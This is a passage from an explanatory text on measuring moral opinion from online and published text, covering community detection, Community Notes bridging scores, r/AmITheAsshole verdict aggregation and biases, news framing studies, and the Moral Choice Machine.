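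Q = (1 / 2m) Σᵢⱼ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ / 2m] δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here m is the number of edges, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if persons i and j are connected and 0 otherwise, and kᵢ is the number of edges person i has. The term kᵢkⱼ / 2m is roughly the expected number of edges between i and j if everyone kept the same number of edges but made them at random. The factor δ(cᵢ, cⱼ) is 1 if i and j are in the same community and 0 otherwise, so only pairs within a community count.

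For example, suppose a network consists of three colleagues and three cousins. Everyone is connected to the others in their own group, and one colleague is connected to one cousin. Each group contains 3/7 of the network's seven edges, while 1/4 would be expected by chance, so treating the groups as two communities gives Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36. Putting all six people in one community gives Q = 0. A program can't try every division of a large network, so some methods start with each person in a separate community and repeatedly merge the two communities that raise Q most.

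Communities often consist of like-minded people because similar people tend to connect, a pattern called homophily. Dehghani, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *Purity Homophily in Social Networks*, studied which moral similarities matter most for homophily. They collected tweets about the American government shutdown of October 2013 and built a network of 188,467 users linked by 14.9 million follow relationships. Two communities contained 93.6% of the users, and a manual check showed that these communities corresponded to Democrats and Republicans.

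The researchers scored the tweets for each moral foundation by comparing word vectors. They took 10 million random pairs of users and counted the steps along the shortest path between them, where a direct follow is one step. The further apart two users were, the more their use of purity language differed, and this also held within each political community. No other foundation showed the same steady increase.

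However, the correlation was only 0.137, so differences in purity language account for less than 2% of the variation in distance. A model that used purity language to predict distance had an error only about 0.3% smaller than models that used the other foundations. The shutdown debate may also have affected the purity scores, because politicians argued over a "clean" funding bill, meaning one without conditions, and "clean" is a purity word in the original moral dictionary.

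Two experiments give the idea better support. In one, with 235 participants analyzed, Dehghani and colleagues told people that a fictional partner shared their views on four moral foundations but differed on the fifth. Participants wanted more distance from the partner when the difference was on purity. In the other, 557 people were told that they were 92% similar to a partner on one foundation, and similarity on purity made them want the partner closer. Purity may well influence whose company people choose, but a snapshot of Twitter can't show whether users followed people like themselves or grew more alike afterwards.

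Homophily also matters when simply counting opinions. If the phone developer collects posts by starting with a few accounts and adding their followers, the sample may contain thousands of people from one group with similar moral views.

### Values of users and communities

Researchers can also combine all of a person's posts into a value profile. The largest such Reddit study described here, *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (van der Meer, Vossen and colleagues, 2023), used 11.4 million comments by about 19,000 users. A classifier marked which of the ten original Schwartz values each comment expressed. The researchers added up each user's results and divided them by that user's total, so that prolific and occasional writers could be compared.

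The researchers expected people who disagreed in a discussion to have less similar value profiles than people who agreed. They tested this on pairs of posts that annotators had labelled as agreeing or disagreeing, taken from forums on Brexit, climate change, Black Lives Matter, the Democrats and the Republicans. They ran 100 tests, varying the measure of similarity and the minimum amount of data per user. Most of the tests favoured no difference. Only six gave reasonable evidence for the expected difference, five of them in the Black Lives Matter forum, where profiles varied most. Epstein and colleagues later summarised the study as finding that dissimilar values go with disagreement, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

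The profiles record how often someone mentions a value, not whether they favour it. A priest who defends tradition and an atheist who attacks it could therefore have similar scores for tradition. To address this, Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, trained a second classifier to judge whether a text is for or against a value. They applied both classifiers to posts and comments from 11,616 subreddits (Reddit forums) and averaged the results for each subreddit.

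Pairs of subreddits with similar descriptions had an average value similarity of 0.81, as did pairs with many users in common. The average for random pairs was 0.64. The vegan forum, the feminist forum and r/MensRights all took a very negative stance on conformity, so a shared attitude to a broad value can be a poor guide to people's views on a particular dispute.

The researchers also compared Reddit with surveys. Tradition came up more in the forums of American states where surveys found more conservatives (a correlation of 0.55) and more religious people (0.63). But these correlations are based only on the first classifier, which records whether tradition comes up. The stance on tradition was negative even in r/religion, so the results don't show that people in the forums of more religious states approve of it.

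Across 32 countries and all ten values, the average correlation between the forum profiles and survey results was −0.03, so a developer couldn't use these profiles to rank countries by their values. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that Reddit users may differ from survey respondents, or that people may behave differently online. Errors in translation and classification could also weaken the correlation.

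### Looking for agreement between opponents

Some methods look for statements that people in opposing groups accept, regardless of each group's size. For example, the participation tool Polis groups participants by how they vote on statements and highlights the statements that all the groups tend to support.

The best-known system of this kind is Community Notes, in which users of X write short corrections to posts and other users rate how helpful they are. An early version displayed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable. In March 2022, the platform replaced its majority rule with one that requires agreement between raters with different points of view (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*).

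The newer rule infers those points of view from the ratings themselves, through a technique called matrix factorisation. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the paper that introduced the method, predict user u's rating of note n as

r̂ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

where 1 means helpful and 0 unhelpful. The number μ is a general baseline, and iᵤ is the rater's leniency. The factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints, so their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they aren't. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's appeal after viewpoint has been taken into account. In the 2022 version, a note needed an iₙ of at least 0.40.

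In a simplified case, μ is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and 190 of them have a factor of 1 while ten have a factor of −1. All 190 approve of the first note, and none of the ten do. The model fits this exactly with fₙ = 0.5 and iₙ = 0, which predicts a rating of 1 from the larger group and 0 from the smaller. The second note has the approval of 171 of the 190 and nine of the ten, so it gets fₙ = 0 and iₙ = 0.4. Both notes would appear under the 84% rule, with 95% and 90% approval respectively, but only the second appears under the newer rule.

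If the ten on the smaller side hadn't rated the first note, we couldn't tell from the ratings alone whether it was partisan or generally helpful, because any iₙ and fₙ that add up to 0.5 would fit. The program therefore adds a penalty of 0.15iₙ² + 0.03fₙ² to its measure of error. The total is smallest at roughly iₙ = 0.08 and fₙ = 0.42. This iₙ is well below the threshold, so a note needs support from both sides to score highly.

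In a survey by Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, people who saw notes chosen by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the figure was 22%. Republicans in particular found the notes chosen by matrix factorisation more helpful.

The method's results depend on which division it is designed to bridge. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that its single line mostly captures left against right. Adding a second line, which they interpret as trust in institutions, improved predictions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that divided raters most there. Some of the unpublished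 notes may have been less helpful anyway, but the one-line model can't record which side of the second division supported them.

These ratings concern helpfulness, so a developer would need people to rate moral statements instead. The resulting bridging scores would show which statements people on both sides of a particular division accept, rather than how many people accept each one. "Couples should agree on rules about phones" might score well even if hardly anyone considers it the most important point. "Secret searches are always wrong" might have majority support and still score poorly because one side rejects it.

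### Posts, people or communities

Even if every post is labelled correctly, the majority view can reverse depending on whether one counts posts, users or communities. Suppose ten users write 800 posts about an act, all condemning it, and another 200 users write one post each, 60 of which condemn it. Then 86% of posts condemn the act, but 33% of users do. Now suppose the ten prolific users and 20 of those 60 form one community, and the other 180 users form a second, in which 40 condemn the act. Giving the two communities equal weight puts condemnation at 61%.

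| What counts equally | Calculation | Share condemning |
|---|---|---|
| Each post | 860 / 1,000 | 86% |
| Each person | 70 / 210 | 33% |
| Each community | (100% + 22%) / 2 | 61% |

The 86% is the chance that a post picked at random condemns the act. This is useful for studying what readers encounter, or what a language model would learn from if it trained on every post. But ten people wrote 93% of the condemning posts.

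The 33% is the share of people who posted who condemn the act. It is the natural figure for a claim about opinion because it counts each person once, however many posts they write. Real posting is often concentrated among a few people too, so a difference like that between 86% and 33% can also occur in real data.

The 61% figure is the average of the two communities' condemnation rates, with each community weighted equally. Each person in the smaller community therefore counts six times as much as each person in the larger one. Equal weighting may be justified if the aim is to stop a large group from drowning out a small one, but 61% is not an estimate of how many people condemn the act. It is also not evidence that the communities agree, since 78% of the larger one did not condemn the act.

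The community figure also depends on where the software draws the boundaries between communities. If it split the 180 people into two groups of 90, with 20 condemning the act in each, equal weighting would give 48% and the apparent majority would disappear. The figure also depends on what the edges represent. If they represent people sharing one another's condemnations, the first community is unanimous partly because of how the researcher defined it.

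## What do verdicts on advice forums show?

On AITA, people answer the phone developer's question directly. For example, a woman describes reading her boyfriend's messages and asks whether she was in the wrong, and strangers reply with their verdicts.

AITA is probably the most widely used source of explicit moral judgements, because each thread already contains a described case, answers in a fixed vocabulary, written reasons, and votes on those answers, all of which a researcher would otherwise have to create. Nautilus puts its membership at 24 million and reports that its moderators call it "a catharsis for the frustrated moral philosopher in all of us". *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) says that anonymity makes people more willing to share sensitive stories and to judge frankly.

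Most of the forum's visitors do not contribute. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) report in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* that the forum had 2.8 million weekly visitors but only 130,000 weekly contributions in August 2026.

### From a thread to a label

A post's title starts with "AITA", or with "WIBTA" ("would I be...") if the writer hasn't acted yet. Commenters reply with the tag NTA, YTA, ESH (everyone was at fault), NAH (no one was) or INFO (the story leaves out something they need to know). After 18 hours, a bot attaches the winning verdict to the post as a label called a flair.

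Published accounts differ on how the bot picks the winner. Nguyen and colleagues write that it takes the tag from the highest-scoring comment. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (Goglia, Vega and Gandelli, 2025) describes it as adding up the upvotes on all comments with each tag. If one NTA comment has 900 upvotes and three YTA comments have 500 each, the flair is NTA by the first account and YTA by the second. Anyone who uses flairs as data needs to know which account is right.

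Many researchers count the verdicts in comments instead. Goglia and colleagues collected 6,366 threads and found that about half of the comments contained no verdict, while a few contained several different ones. Researchers usually drop both kinds, along with INFO comments, then combine YTA with ESH as "at fault" and NTA with NAH as "not at fault".

Each simplification discards something. Suppose 100 people judge the woman who read her boyfriend's messages:

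| Verdict | Number | Was she at fault? | Was he at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | 48 | No | Yes |
| YTA | 30 | Yes | No |
| ESH | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| NAH | 7 | No | No |

The flair would probably be NTA, which doesn't show that 45 people thought she had done something wrong. The two-way count shows the 55 to 45 split, but not that 63 people blamed the boyfriend. A developer who saw only the flair might teach the chatbot that searching a phone is fine in such a case, even though commenters were almost evenly divided.

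A majority label is also unreliable when few people have commented. *Scruples* (2020), a dataset of 32,766 AITA stories, labels each story with its highest-scoring category, and the median story has eight judgements. Suppose 60% of all potential commenters would find a writer at fault. If eight of them comment at random, a majority will find the writer at fault 59% of the time, they will tie 23% of the time, and a majority will find the writer not at fault 17% of the time. The dataset also contains the counts behind each label, so researchers can instead use the share of judgements in each category.

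Counting votes includes some readers who don't comment, but it also gives popular comments more weight. Chen and colleagues counted comments because votes are available only as running totals and tend to accumulate on the majority's side. In the study of 369,161 posts described below, the at-fault shares from the two methods correlated at 0.96. The choice therefore matters little for averages over many posts, although it could still change the result of a close thread.

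### Twenty-nine kinds of dilemma

In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) studied what people ask about on AITA and what commenters condemn. They kept only posts with at least five comments, and only comments with an explicit verdict, which left 369,161 posts and about 11 million comments from April 2018 to July 2021.

Three of the researchers read about 400 posts and listed recurring kinds of dilemma, rather than starting from moral foundations theory. They refined the list on another 100 posts and ended up with 29 types. Online participants then labelled 5,090 posts, and the researchers used those labels to train a classifier for the remaining posts. In a test on six broader themes, the classifier's scores correlated at 0.51 with the human ratings on average, compared with 0.58 for a single human rater. Its label for any one post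 is therefore rough, but much of the random error should cancel out over thousands of posts.

The most common type was relational transgression, or doing something the other person in a relationship disapproves of. It appeared in 44.2% of posts. Overreacting to someone's behaviour appeared in 35.7%, and relational omission, failing to do what the other person expects, in 24.0%. A post could belong to several types. Privacy violations appeared in only 2.3%, which is still about 8,500 posts.

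Yudkin and colleagues measured condemnation as the share of each post's verdicts that were YTA or ESH, weighted by upvotes. They used only posts whose writer had committed the act in question, and the average was 31%.

| Type of dilemma | Average share finding the writer at fault |
|---|---|
| Cheating in a cooperative or trusting situation | 45.3% |
| Misrepresentation (deliberate dishonesty) | 43.2% |
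| Judgmentalness | 42.7% |
| Intentional harm | 39.2% |
| Concealment | 35.1% |
| Unintended harm | 34.7% |
| Relational omission | 23.6% |

Commenters condemned cheating and misrepresentation more often than intentional harm, but the difference between cheating and intentional harm was only 0.15 standard deviations, so the two types overlap heavily. Yudkin and colleagues also note that flagrant cases of harm are probably missing, because people post cases they are unsure about. The post that best matched "intentional harm" was about a deliberate insult. The verdicts therefore don't show that people think lying is worse than hurting someone.

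The researchers also scored the posts with the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary. The type concerned with dividing resources fairly correlated at 0.29 with the fairness foundation, but misrepresentation, privacy violation, revealing secrets and relational omission all correlated below 0.1 with every foundation. The researchers conclude that everyday moral experience can't be reduced to the foundations. That may be true, but the dictionary only scores words and the classifier makes mistakes, and both would weaken the correlations even if the theory covered every type. The results are stronger evidence against using this dictionary to find privacy disputes than against the theory behind it.

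### Checking the forum against other people

AITA users may not resemble the wider population, so Yudkin and colleagues recruited a sample of American adults matched to the census. Participants described an experience that had made them worry about being "in the wrong", and 510 remained after the researchers removed answers that were too short or written by ChatGPT. Another 144 people then sorted the stories into the 29 types and rated how wrong the writers had been.

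Across the 29 types, frequency on AITA correlated at 0.73 with frequency in the sample. The researchers had predicted a correlation of at least 0.4 before collecting the data. This is good evidence that the forum's dilemmas resemble those that Americans remember from their own lives. However, unintended harm was the most common type in the sample, and privacy violations appeared in more than 10% of its stories, compared with 2.3% on AITA. Some of this gap may arise because people labelled the sample's stories, while a classifier labelled most of the forum's. Still, a developer who relied on AITA could greatly underestimate how often people worry about privacy.

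The types that AITA users condemned most tended to be the ones that 144 judges rated as most wrong. The correlation was 0.68, in an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. With only 29 types, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.42 to 0.84. The judges saw no AITA posts in this part of the study. They read stories supplied by a sample that matched the census, but the people in that sample didn't judge the stories.

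A correlation also doesn't measure how much blame people assign overall. If the public condemned each of the 29 types exactly 30 percentage points more often than AITA does, the correlation would be 1, even though the public would condemn every type more than half the time and AITA condemns none of them that often.

Two groups can also agree about a type of act overall but disagree about individual cases. Suppose AITA users condemn 10% of phone searches that follow a lie and 60% of those done out of curiosity, while the public condemns 60% and 10% respectively. If both kinds of search are equally common, each group condemns 35% of phone searches, and a comparison by type would show perfect agreement.

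The online participants also judged the 5,090 labelled posts themselves, which provides a more direct test. Their verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the forum's, so one set accounts for about 35% of the variation in the other. The true agreement could be higher, because a typical post had only three or four outside raters, which makes their average noisy. It could also be lower on ordinary posts. The researchers chose equal numbers of posts that the forum had clearly acquitted, clearly condemned and disagreed about, and including so many clear cases tends to raise a correlation.

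### How the forum affects its verdicts

Every verdict depends on one person's account. If a woman doesn't mention that she had already searched her boyfriend's phone twice, commenters will judge a more sympathetic case than the real one. They can ask for more information, but she is the one who answers. Outside raters read the same account, so they can't detect the omission either. Their agreement with the forum shows only that both groups react similarly to her version.

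The cases are also limited to those people choose to post. Someone who is sure they did nothing wrong has little reason to ask, and people who know they did something terrible may not want to. The judges are whoever chose to open the thread and reply. Moderators delete some posts and comments and ban some users, so a researcher who collects threads later will miss part of what people wrote.

Commenters on the forum judge whether a person is an asshole, but a developer may want to know whether an act was wrong. A commenter could think that the woman shouldn't have read the messages but that it would be harsh to call her an asshole for it. A commenter could also call someone an asshole for insisting on their rights in a cruel way, even if the act itself was permissible. With this difference in mind, Yudkin and colleagues asked the 144 judges whether writers were "in the wrong", and the correlation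 of 0.68 suggests that the wording doesn't completely reorder the types. The wording may still change the verdict in a particular case or the overall level of blame.

In a sample of 126,716 verdicts from 2018 to 2022, 70% found the writer not at fault, so a program that always answered NTA would match the verdict 70% of the time. Verdicts may favour writers because writers tell their stories favourably, because people post when they expect support, or because those who worry about their behaviour have usually behaved well. The 70% figure alone doesn't show which of these explanations apply, and a developer shouldn't treat it as a measure of public tolerance for the acts described.

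### What commenters see before they judge

Unlike survey respondents, who answer separately, commenters on AITA can read earlier answers. Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters with 2,159 people recruited online. Each participant read two of 135 AITA dilemmas, gave a verdict and a confidence rating, and then answered again. Before answering again, some saw what share of AITA users agreed with them, but no arguments. A control group instead did a topic-selection task for each dilemma and saw nothing about others' verdicts.

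Participants in the control group changed their verdict or became less confident in 5.3% of judgements. Among participants who saw how opinion was split, this happened in 15.9% of judgements. The figure was 27.3% for those who learned that they were in the minority and 7.9% for those in the majority. Seeing the split also made many people more confident. Where confidence could still rise, it did so in 25.9% of judgements, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

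Votes can also influence later votes. In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), researchers gave Reddit posts a single random upvote or downvote, which raised or lowered their later scores on average. The experiment covered Reddit in general, not AITA comments, but the same process could turn a comment's small early lead into a large one.

One might therefore expect commenters to follow the flair once it appears. Goglia and colleagues tested this on 4,695 threads by comparing verdicts from before and after the 18-hour mark. They measured disagreement with entropy:

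H = −Σⱼ p(j) log p(j)

where p(j) is the share of verdicts with tag j. Entropy is zero if everyone gives the same verdict and highest if all the tags are equally common. If people copied the flair, the verdicts should become more alike.

Later commenters tended to agree with the majority about whether the poster was at fault but to choose a different tag from the flair, such as NAH under a post marked NTA. They also gave fewer verdicts. The researchers interpret this as anti-conformity, a tendency to move away from the group's position.

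This seems to contradict the experiment, but Chen and colleagues asked the same people twice, while the forum study mostly compared early commenters with later ones. Only about 1% of the forum's users returned to give a new verdict after the flair appeared. Later readers who fully agree with the flair may just upvote a comment that already says so, which would leave more of the new comments to people who want to qualify the verdict. The flair could then make comments more varied even if it makes readers' opinions more alike.

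### Siding with people like oneself

*Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy in the r/AmITheAsshole* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2026) examined whether commenters are more lenient towards people of their own gender or age. AITA users often give both in their posts, as in "F29" for a 29-year-old woman. The researchers took commenters' gender and age from posts the commenters had written, and kept only details that a pattern-matching program and a language model had both extracted. The final sample, the one with 70% acquittals, comes from 18,111 commenters on 36,163 posts.

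The researchers modelled the probability p of a not-at-fault verdict roughly as

ln[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁G + b₂A + … + u + v

where G is 1 if the commenter and the writer have the same gender and 0 otherwise, and A is higher the closer they are in age. The omitted terms include each person's gender and age, and the post's topic, length and score. The term u allows some posts to attract more acquittals than others, and v allows some commenters to be more lenient. The number b₁ therefore estimates the effect of a shared gender after allowing for how sympathetic the story is and how harsh the judge is.

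Commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to acquit a writer of their own gender. Similarity in age had a smaller effect. Commenters were about one percentage point more likely to acquit a writer their own age than one whose age differed from theirs by a factor of 1.5 (for example, 20 versus 30). This effect was clearest among younger commenters.

Commenters' favouritism towards their own gender depended on the gender of the other person in the conflict. Hou and colleagues looked separately at 71,887 comments on posts that also gave this person's gender and age. When the writer and the other person had different genders, commenters were 5.43 points more likely to acquit a writer of their own gender. When they had the same gender, the estimated effect was −0.29 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that commenters take sides between groups and aren't simply kinder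 to people like themselves.

These effects are small for a single comment, but they don't cancel out when one group does most of the judging. Women wrote 81% of the comments in the sample. Commenters shared the gender of the post's writer 82% of the time when the writer was a woman and 20% of the time when the writer was a man. If nothing else differed, favouritism of 3.18 points towards writers of the commenter's own gender would give women about two more acquittals per 100 verdicts than men. That difference could change the overall verdict in a thread about a phone search only if the vote was close.

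The study is observational, so the pattern could come from something else that people of the same gender share, such as similar experiences. It also leaves out the 70% or so of users who only comment and never post a story that might reveal their age and gender. A causal analysis by Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2025) found that gender does not bias AITA judgements. Hou and colleagues reply that such analyses often ignore who the commenter is.

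### Forums that reward changing one's mind

On r/ChangeMyView, another Reddit forum, users post an opinion they are willing to reconsider and award a symbol called a delta to anyone who changes their mind, even in part. Direct replies have to challenge the post, so a researcher can't count them as votes. If "Reading a partner's phone is always wrong" draws 200 objections, many may come from people who agree with it.

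A delta shows that a particular argument moved a particular person, which AITA verdicts rarely do. Deltas are therefore somewhat better evidence of considered judgement, since the person has at least faced objections. But the posters volunteered to be persuaded, and a skilful argument can move someone towards a worse view. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about their own experiment, in which people revised their moral judgements after seeing only percentages. The experiment recorded whether people changed their judgements but could not establish whether the new ones were better.

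## What do news and academic writing show?

Anyone with an account can post on a forum, but news and academic writing come from far fewer people, and editors and reviewers decide which of their texts appear. If the phone developer turns from AITA to newspapers and journals, the material will be more carefully written but also filtered by more people.

### How a private dispute becomes news

Editors decide what becomes a story. Many couples share their phone passwords, but newspapers don't report it when an ordinary couple does so. They may report a phone search that led to a court case or involved a celebrity. A collection of news articles will therefore overrepresent searches that ended badly.

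Journalists also choose a frame. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025), a paper on automatic news summaries, describes framing as highlighting some aspects of an event to influence how readers define, explain, judge and want to solve the problem. A journalist could present the same phone search as an invasion of privacy, a wife's discovery of an affair or controlling behaviour, without changing the facts.

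Finally, reporters choose whose moral claims to print. An article about snooping might quote a lawyer, a therapist and one of the partners, and a dictionary program would count all their moral words toward the newspaper's score. This could matter a lot for political news. *An Empirical Exploration of Moral Foundations Theory in Partisan News Sources* (Fulgoni, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) found that partisan outlets often write about their opponents. For example, conservative sources mentioned Nancy Pelosi and Al Gore, and liberal sources mentioned Mike Huckabee. Some of the moral language in conservative articles may therefore come from liberals, and vice versa.

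Software can recover part of this information from grammar. Given the sentence "The United States condemned North Korea", the program that accompanies the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary can identify the United States as the country doing the condemning, but it can't determine whether the journalist agrees.

### Breitbart, the Huffington Post and other outlets

Hopp, Fisher and colleagues (2020) built the extended dictionary from passages that readers had highlighted. They used it to compare Breitbart, which they class as far-right, with the Huffington Post, which they class as far-left. The articles dated from November 2016 to January 2017 and came from a set of 1,985 that the researchers had kept out of the highlighting task. Breitbart emphasized loyalty and authority more, while the Huffington Post emphasized care and fairness more. The New York Times was more balanced.

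This fits earlier survey research, in which liberals gave more weight to care and fairness, and conservatives to loyalty, authority and purity. But Hopp and colleagues ran the comparison to check their dictionary and treated the expected pattern as a sign that it works. Citing the result as evidence that the two sides have these moral concerns is therefore partly circular. The articles also can't show how much moral content news has in general, because the researchers excluded any under 500 words and any with no words from the original moral dictionary.

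Fulgoni and colleagues used the original dictionary on 17 issues, including abortion, climate change and vaccines. They found a similar pattern, except that liberal sources used slightly more purity words than conservative ones. A single word may explain some of the differences. In coverage of Freddie Gray, who died after being injured in police custody in Baltimore, conservative sources scored especially high on the subversion of authority. The researchers think this is probably because of "riot", which is on the dictionary's authority list. Liberal sources preferred "uprising", which also frames the event morally but isn't in the dictionary.

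Mokhberian, Abeliuk and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Framing and Ideological Bias of News*, used word vectors instead of counts. They collected 3,242 headlines about immigration and 29,345 about elections, mostly from 2016 and the first half of 2017, from outlets that a media-rating site classed as liberal or conservative. For each foundation, they subtracted the average vector of its vice words from the average vector of its virtue words. This produces an axis that runs, for example, from harm to care. A headline's bias is the average cosine between its words and the axis, and its intensity is

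I = (1 / n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − b)²

where n is the number of words, cᵢ is the cosine for word i, and b is the bias of the whole collection. Suppose b is 0 and a headline consists of "protect", with a cosine of 0.4, and "attack", with a cosine of −0.4. Its bias is 0 because the two words cancel out, but its intensity is 0.16, which shows that the headline concerns care or harm.

The researchers combined these scores with those of a classifier trained on tweets to predict whether a headline came from a liberal or conservative outlet. The predictions were correct for 70% of immigration headlines and 67% of election headlines, compared with about 50% for guessing. However, the two sides emphasised different foundations than in the other studies. Conservative headlines emphasised care more, particularly its violation, while liberal headlines emphasised purity more, along with authority in election stories.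 Only the purity result agrees with Fulgoni and colleagues' findings.

The word lists may explain some of the disagreement. Mokhberian and colleagues used a list that counts "immigrant" and "foreign" as vice words for loyalty, so a headline about immigrants scores closer to betrayal however an editor frames it. They also note that their bias measure ignores negation, so "This is not fair" scores as fair. The three studies together give good evidence that partisan outlets describe the same issues in different words. Which foundation each side favours seems to depend on the issue, the kind of text and the method.

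### Predicting survey answers from the news

The comparisons of outlets don't involve readers, but Chu and colleagues (2023) connected news to survey answers in *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion*. They took BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts missing words, and trained it further on material from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times and NPR. They then turned survey questions into sentences with a gap, such as "Closing most businesses is ___ to fight the outbreak", and the model assigned a probability to each possible answer, such as "necessary" or "unnecessary". They compared the models' predictions with the answers of people who used those news sources.

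On Pew's questions about COVID-19, the adapted models had a correlation of 0.46, accounting for about 21% of the variation in the answers. BERT without the extra training had a correlation of 0.27, accounting for about 7%. On consumer confidence, the adapted models' correlation was only 0.10, or 1% of the variation.

The improvement on COVID-19 may come from training on newer text rather than from an outlet's point of view. BERT predates the pandemic, so almost any news from 2020 would have taught it which words go with masks and lockdowns. Better evidence that the outlet's view matters would be a model trained on Fox News predicting Fox viewers' answers more accurately than CNN viewers' answers. The survey questions also weren't about morality. Whether closing businesses is necessary depends partly on facts about the virus, so a model that predicts answers to such questions may not predict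 whether people think it is wrong to read a partner's messages.

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) later took a more direct approach, training language models on survey answers themselves, using a dataset of 3,362 questions. This makes sense if the only goal is to predict polls, but it doesn't help explain how news and opinion are related.

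### Does news reflect its readers' morality or shape it?

A developer could use news as a rough record of its readers' moral views if it mostly reflects them. If it mostly shapes those views, the articles show what editors chose to emphasise, and a new owner could change the results. Fulgoni and colleagues expect partisan outlets to choose frames that appeal to their readers' existing moral concerns, while Mokhberian and colleagues write that framing affects readers' opinions. Both could be true, but neither group tested its claim. Chu and colleagues say their method doesn't measure causality. A model trained on Fox News could predict viewers' answers because the channel persuaded them or because they chose it for views they already shared.

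Researchers could survey the same people repeatedly to see whether coverage or opinion changes first, but the order can be misleading about whether coverage influences opinion. If a politician's wife admits to reading his messages, newspapers will cover it the next day, while people may take a week to decide what they think. Opinion would then change after coverage even if people were influenced only by their friends.

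An experiment avoids this problem. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about a phone search framed as either a breach of privacy or the discovery of an affair, then ask everyone whether such searches are acceptable. A difference between the groups would show that framing can change answers, but people normally choose what they read. Researchers would therefore need to know which outlets participants use, preferably from browsing records as well as self-reports, to check whether the frame affects an outlet's regular readers or only people who would never open it. They should also ask again a month later, since the effect may fade.

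Chance differences in exposure can serve the same purpose outside the laboratory. If a cable company gives a news channel a low number in one town and a high number in another, more people in the first town may come across it, for reasons unrelated to their opinions. If the towns were otherwise alike, a later difference in moral views would suggest that the channel caused it. To test whether readers' views affect coverage, researchers could send survey results on readers' moral views to randomly chosen editors and see whether their coverage moves closer to those views than other editors' coverage does.

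### What academic writing contains

Moral philosophers argue about which acts are right. Moral psychologists study which acts people consider right, and why. Companies, governments and academic groups publish statements of AI ethics principles, which often list values such as fairness, transparency and privacy. For example, a philosopher might argue that a cheating husband keeps his right to private messages, and a psychologist might measure how many people agree. A statement of principles might include only the general rule that AI systems should respect privacy.

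Of these texts, only the psychologist's paper offers direct evidence about the public. A developer should check who took part and use the paper's results instead of counting the moral words in it. The statement of principles shows what its signatories were willing to endorse publicly, but two organisations can both endorse privacy and still disagree about almost every case.

Researchers who work on moral software use psychology more than philosophy. In the review by Vida and colleagues, 59 of the 92 papers mentioned moral psychology, while 26 mentioned an ethical theory, such as consequentialism. Only 16 discussed such a theory in detail.

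Philosophy papers that cite many of the same works often belong to the same debate, so community detection on a citation network could separate research on privacy between partners from research on government surveillance. A topic model could then identify the subjects each debate covers, and a person or a language model could read the central papers and list their arguments, objections and distinctions.

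The distinctions may be the most useful part for a chatbot. It matters whether the partner agreed to the search, whether there were grounds for suspicion, and whether lying to someone weakens the liar's claim to privacy from them. Philosophers call losing a right through wrongdoing "forfeiture". "If my father can deceive my mother for a year, she can read his texts" relies on this idea, and a chatbot that recognises it can discuss the argument instead of just noticing that the writer is angry.

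Expert agreement is harder to infer. Philosophers often cite a paper in order to criticise it, so one with 300 citations may have convinced hardly anyone. They also have little reason to publish a defence of something their colleagues already accept. If nearly all philosophers thought secret phone searches were usually wrong, most new papers might still be about exceptions, because those leave room for a new argument. Asking philosophers directly would be more reliable than counting their papers' conclusions, which would make them seem more divided than they are.

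Philosophers' views aren't public opinion. People who write academic papers have unusually long educations, and international journals publish mostly in English. The usual division of ethics into consequentialism, ethics based on duties, and ethics based on character comes from Western philosophy, according to Vida and colleagues. A developer who sorts every argument into these three groups may misrepresent arguments from other traditions.

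Psychology papers contain data about the public, but publication bias can distort their combined results. Suppose 100 teams study whether people judge men more harshly than women for searching a partner's phone, and in fact there is no difference. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about five teams will find a difference by chance. If journals publish those five studies and only ten of the other 95, a third of the published papers will report a difference that doesn't exist. A language model that summarises the published papers will reproduce the error.

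Few studies appear to use academic writing to infer public values. The papers reviewed by Vida and colleagues rely heavily on social media data, with 32 using Twitter and nine using Reddit.

### The Moral Choice Machine

In 2019, Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues introduced the Moral Choice Machine, a program that uses patterns in text to score how acceptable actions are. The first version mainly handled single verbs. In *The Moral Choice Machine* (2020), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues extended it to phrases such as "kill time" and "kill people" and applied it to news, old books, religious texts and constitutions.

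The program inserts an action into ten questions, such as "Should I …?" and "Is it okay to …?", and turns each question and its two possible answers into vectors. The score for one question is

score = cos(yes, question) − cos(no, question)

and the action's overall score is the average of the ten. For example, if "Should I read her messages?" has a cosine of 0.52 with "Yes, you should" and 0.55 with "No, you should not", the score for that question is −0.03. A higher score is supposed to mean that the action is more acceptable.

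Schramowski and colleagues took a model already trained on forums, news sites, Wikipedia and other sources. They trained it further on each collection of text, partly on predicting the sentences before and after a given one. They then ranked the same list of actions for every collection, with 1 as the most positive. The table shows some of the ranks.

| Action | News, 1996–97 | News, 2008–09 | Religious texts and constitutions | Books, 1510–1699 | Books, 1800–99 |
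|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Become a good parent | 1 | 9 | 31 | 26 | 3 |
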